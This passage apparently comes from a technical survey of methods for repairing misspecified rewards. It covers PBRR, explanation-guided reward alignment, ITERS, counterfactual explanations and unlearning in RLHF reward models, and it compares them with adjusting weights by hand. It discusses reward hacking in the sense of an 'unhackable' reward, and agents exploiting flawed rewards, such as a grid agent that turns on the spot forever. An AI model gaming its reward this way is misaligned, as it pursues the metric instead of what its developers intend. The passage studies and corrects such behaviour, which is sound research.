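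These results are strong, but they come from three random seeds and simulated people whose choices followed the true reward with some noise. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting so many preferences from experts would have been too costly.

They also prove a limit on regret, the total shortfall from the best possible return over T rounds. The limit grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as many rounds roughly double the limit on total regret and halve the limit on average regret per round. The theorem assumes that a trip's true return is a weighted sum of known features, that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that the weights and features have known bounds. It also requires extra exploration between policies that might still be optimal, and the tested version leaves this exploration out.

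A separate theorem shows that once the policy in the tested version stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The repaired reward is therefore unhackable on that pair of policies, in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. But the proof assumes noise-free choices based on how far each trip falls short of optimal decisions, and comparisons between all the trips that the two policies can produce. The experiments did not meet those conditions, because the simulated choices were noisy and based on total reward. The guarantee is also weak if the reference policy is poor.

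### Feedback on the reasons

Ranking one drive above another doesn't tell the agent why it is better. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a car that learns its reward from ranked drives, all of which show dogs with their owners. The rankings fit both a reward for stopping for people with dogs and a reward for stopping for people or dogs. These rewards lead to different behavior when the car meets a dog alone.

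In their method, a tester picks a situation and asks the agent to explain its reward there. The agent reports the reward and how strongly each input affects it. If the car gives little weight to the dog, the tester can reject the explanation and either supply the right one or choose the better of two alternatives. The method then rules out or penalises rewards that would produce the wrong explanation.

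For a reward that is a weighted sum, Mahmud and colleagues prove that one exact explanation from the tester reveals every weight, but that explanation is itself the list of weights. Asking the tester to choose between explanations is more realistic. In their analysis, k choices cut the range of possible rewards to 1/2ᵏ of its size on average, so seven choices remove about 99%. The analysis assumes that the explanations are random, which Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge may not hold. Their experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

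The feedback helped in all five small test tasks when the explanations gave the direction of each input's effect. In a version of Lavaland, the average reward rose from −7.72 to the optimum of −2.50. More ranked drives would not have achieved this, because the accuracy of weighted sums on new situations stopped improving after 128 drives.

Saliency maps were less reliable because they show only the size of an effect. In the dog-walking task, the agent could learn that dogs mattered but not whether to stop for them. The maps lowered the average reward to −15.6, compared with −4.19 without any feedback on explanations.

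Gajcin and colleagues let users explain what is wrong with the agent's behaviour instead. Their method, ITERS, pauses training at intervals and shows the agent's ten best runs. The user marks a bad stretch and gives a reason, which can be an input, a set of actions, or a rule such as "more than five orders in a week". ITERS then makes 10,000 variations of the stretch that keep the important part and randomise the rest. A neural network learns to recognise the behaviour from these variations, and ITERS penalises the agent for it, more heavily the more often the user has marked it.

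With simulated users, ITERS corrected three rewards, each missing one penalty: for turning on the spot in a grid, changing lanes on a highway, or deliveries to a shop. It needed an average of 3 marked stretches in the grid, about 4 in the shop and about 123 on the highway. On the highway, Gajcin and colleagues tracked lane changes instead of the true reward, so the result doesn't show what happened to collisions.

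ITERS can supply a missing penalty, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give it. The researchers tuned this weight by hand. On the highway, a weight of 2 worked, but 0.5 and 1 did not reduce lane changes enough. In the grid, 0.1 worked faster than 0.2, possibly because the stronger penalty also discouraged good actions.

### Rewards without named terms

Many language models learn from a reward model, a neural network that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. Its last layer usually calculates a weighted sum, but the features in that sum aren't labeled, so a developer can't look up the weight on politeness and lower it.

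A developer can still investigate what such a network rewards. The method in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) shows the user two short sequences that start in the same state, with the average reward for each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, the user may infer that swerving lowers the reward. The researchers tested the method in a simulated rescue from a burning building, using another neural network in place of human users. The pairs helped that network predict the learned reward, though not perfectly. The method can diagnose a fault but does not correct it.

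Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, also attempt a repair. They start from a bad answer and look for the training comparisons that led the reward model to score it highly. For each comparison, they subtract the features of the rejected answer from those of the chosen one. They then add comparisons to a set, nearest first, until a weighted average of the set's differences matches the bad answer's features, or comes as close as the training data allow.

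Next, they run the reward model's training in reverse on those comparisons to weaken their effect. Finally, they fine-tune the language model on the new reward, but only for prompts that had bad answers. A penalty discourages changes to its answers on the other prompts in the same set. Deleting the comparisons and retraining from scratch would take longer and could harm answers that had benefited from them.

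The experiments used models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters and 500 prompts for finding bad answers. On a dialogue test, GPT-4 preferred the smallest model's answers to the model's answers from before reinforcement learning 68.0% of the time. After the repair, this rose to 78.5%. The largest model's figure on a summarisation test rose from 68.4% to 72.5%. The repaired models improved less across all 500 prompts than on those with bad answers, which the researchers take as a sign that some good answers got slightly worse.

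GPT-4's judgements are the better evidence, because the other judge in each task was the same reward model that had labelled the answers as bad. The researchers treat the improvement as confirmation that they found the right training data, but they mainly compare their results with models that had no further training. A fairer test would fine-tune another model in the same way after unlearning training comparisons picked at random. The method also assumes that misleading training comparisons caused the fault, so it doesn't address problems that the training data never covered.

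### When changing a weight by hand is enough

Changing a weight takes less work than most of these methods. It needs no preferences, reference policy or marked trips, and the developer can often test it with one round of training. The experiments with PBRR and ITERS both used simulated feedback, so it is unclear how much work these methods would take with real users. Inverse reward design needs less human input, but it requires working out how an agent would behave under many alternative rewards.

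A weight is also easier to inspect than a learned correction. An operator can read that avoiding one close pass is worth 10 watt-hours, disagree, and ask for 5. The corrections in PBRR and ITERS are neural networks. A developer could add one as a component in reward decomposition and see how much it affected a decision, but not what it was penalising.

Reweighting is enough when the reward terms cover what the operator cares about, the measurements are accurate where the agent will work, and the wanted behaviour stays the best one over a wide enough range of weights. The operator who would use 10 watt-hours to avoid a close pass meets these conditions if the sensors work. With a close-pass weight of 5, the energy weight should fall from 2 to 0.5. The hill route then scores 95.1 and the market square 92.1, and the energy weight could rise to 1.25 before the robot went back to the square.

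A reward that seems to lack a term may only need a new weight. In the ITERS grid, reaching the goal earned 1 point, each step forward lost 1 and turning had no penalty, so the agent turned on the spot forever. Gajcin and colleagues treated this as a missing penalty for turning, but a larger reward for the goal could also work. The grid is five squares by five, so the goal is never more than eight steps away. If the goal were worth 10 points, walking there would earn at least 2 without discounting, while turning on the spot would still earn nothing.
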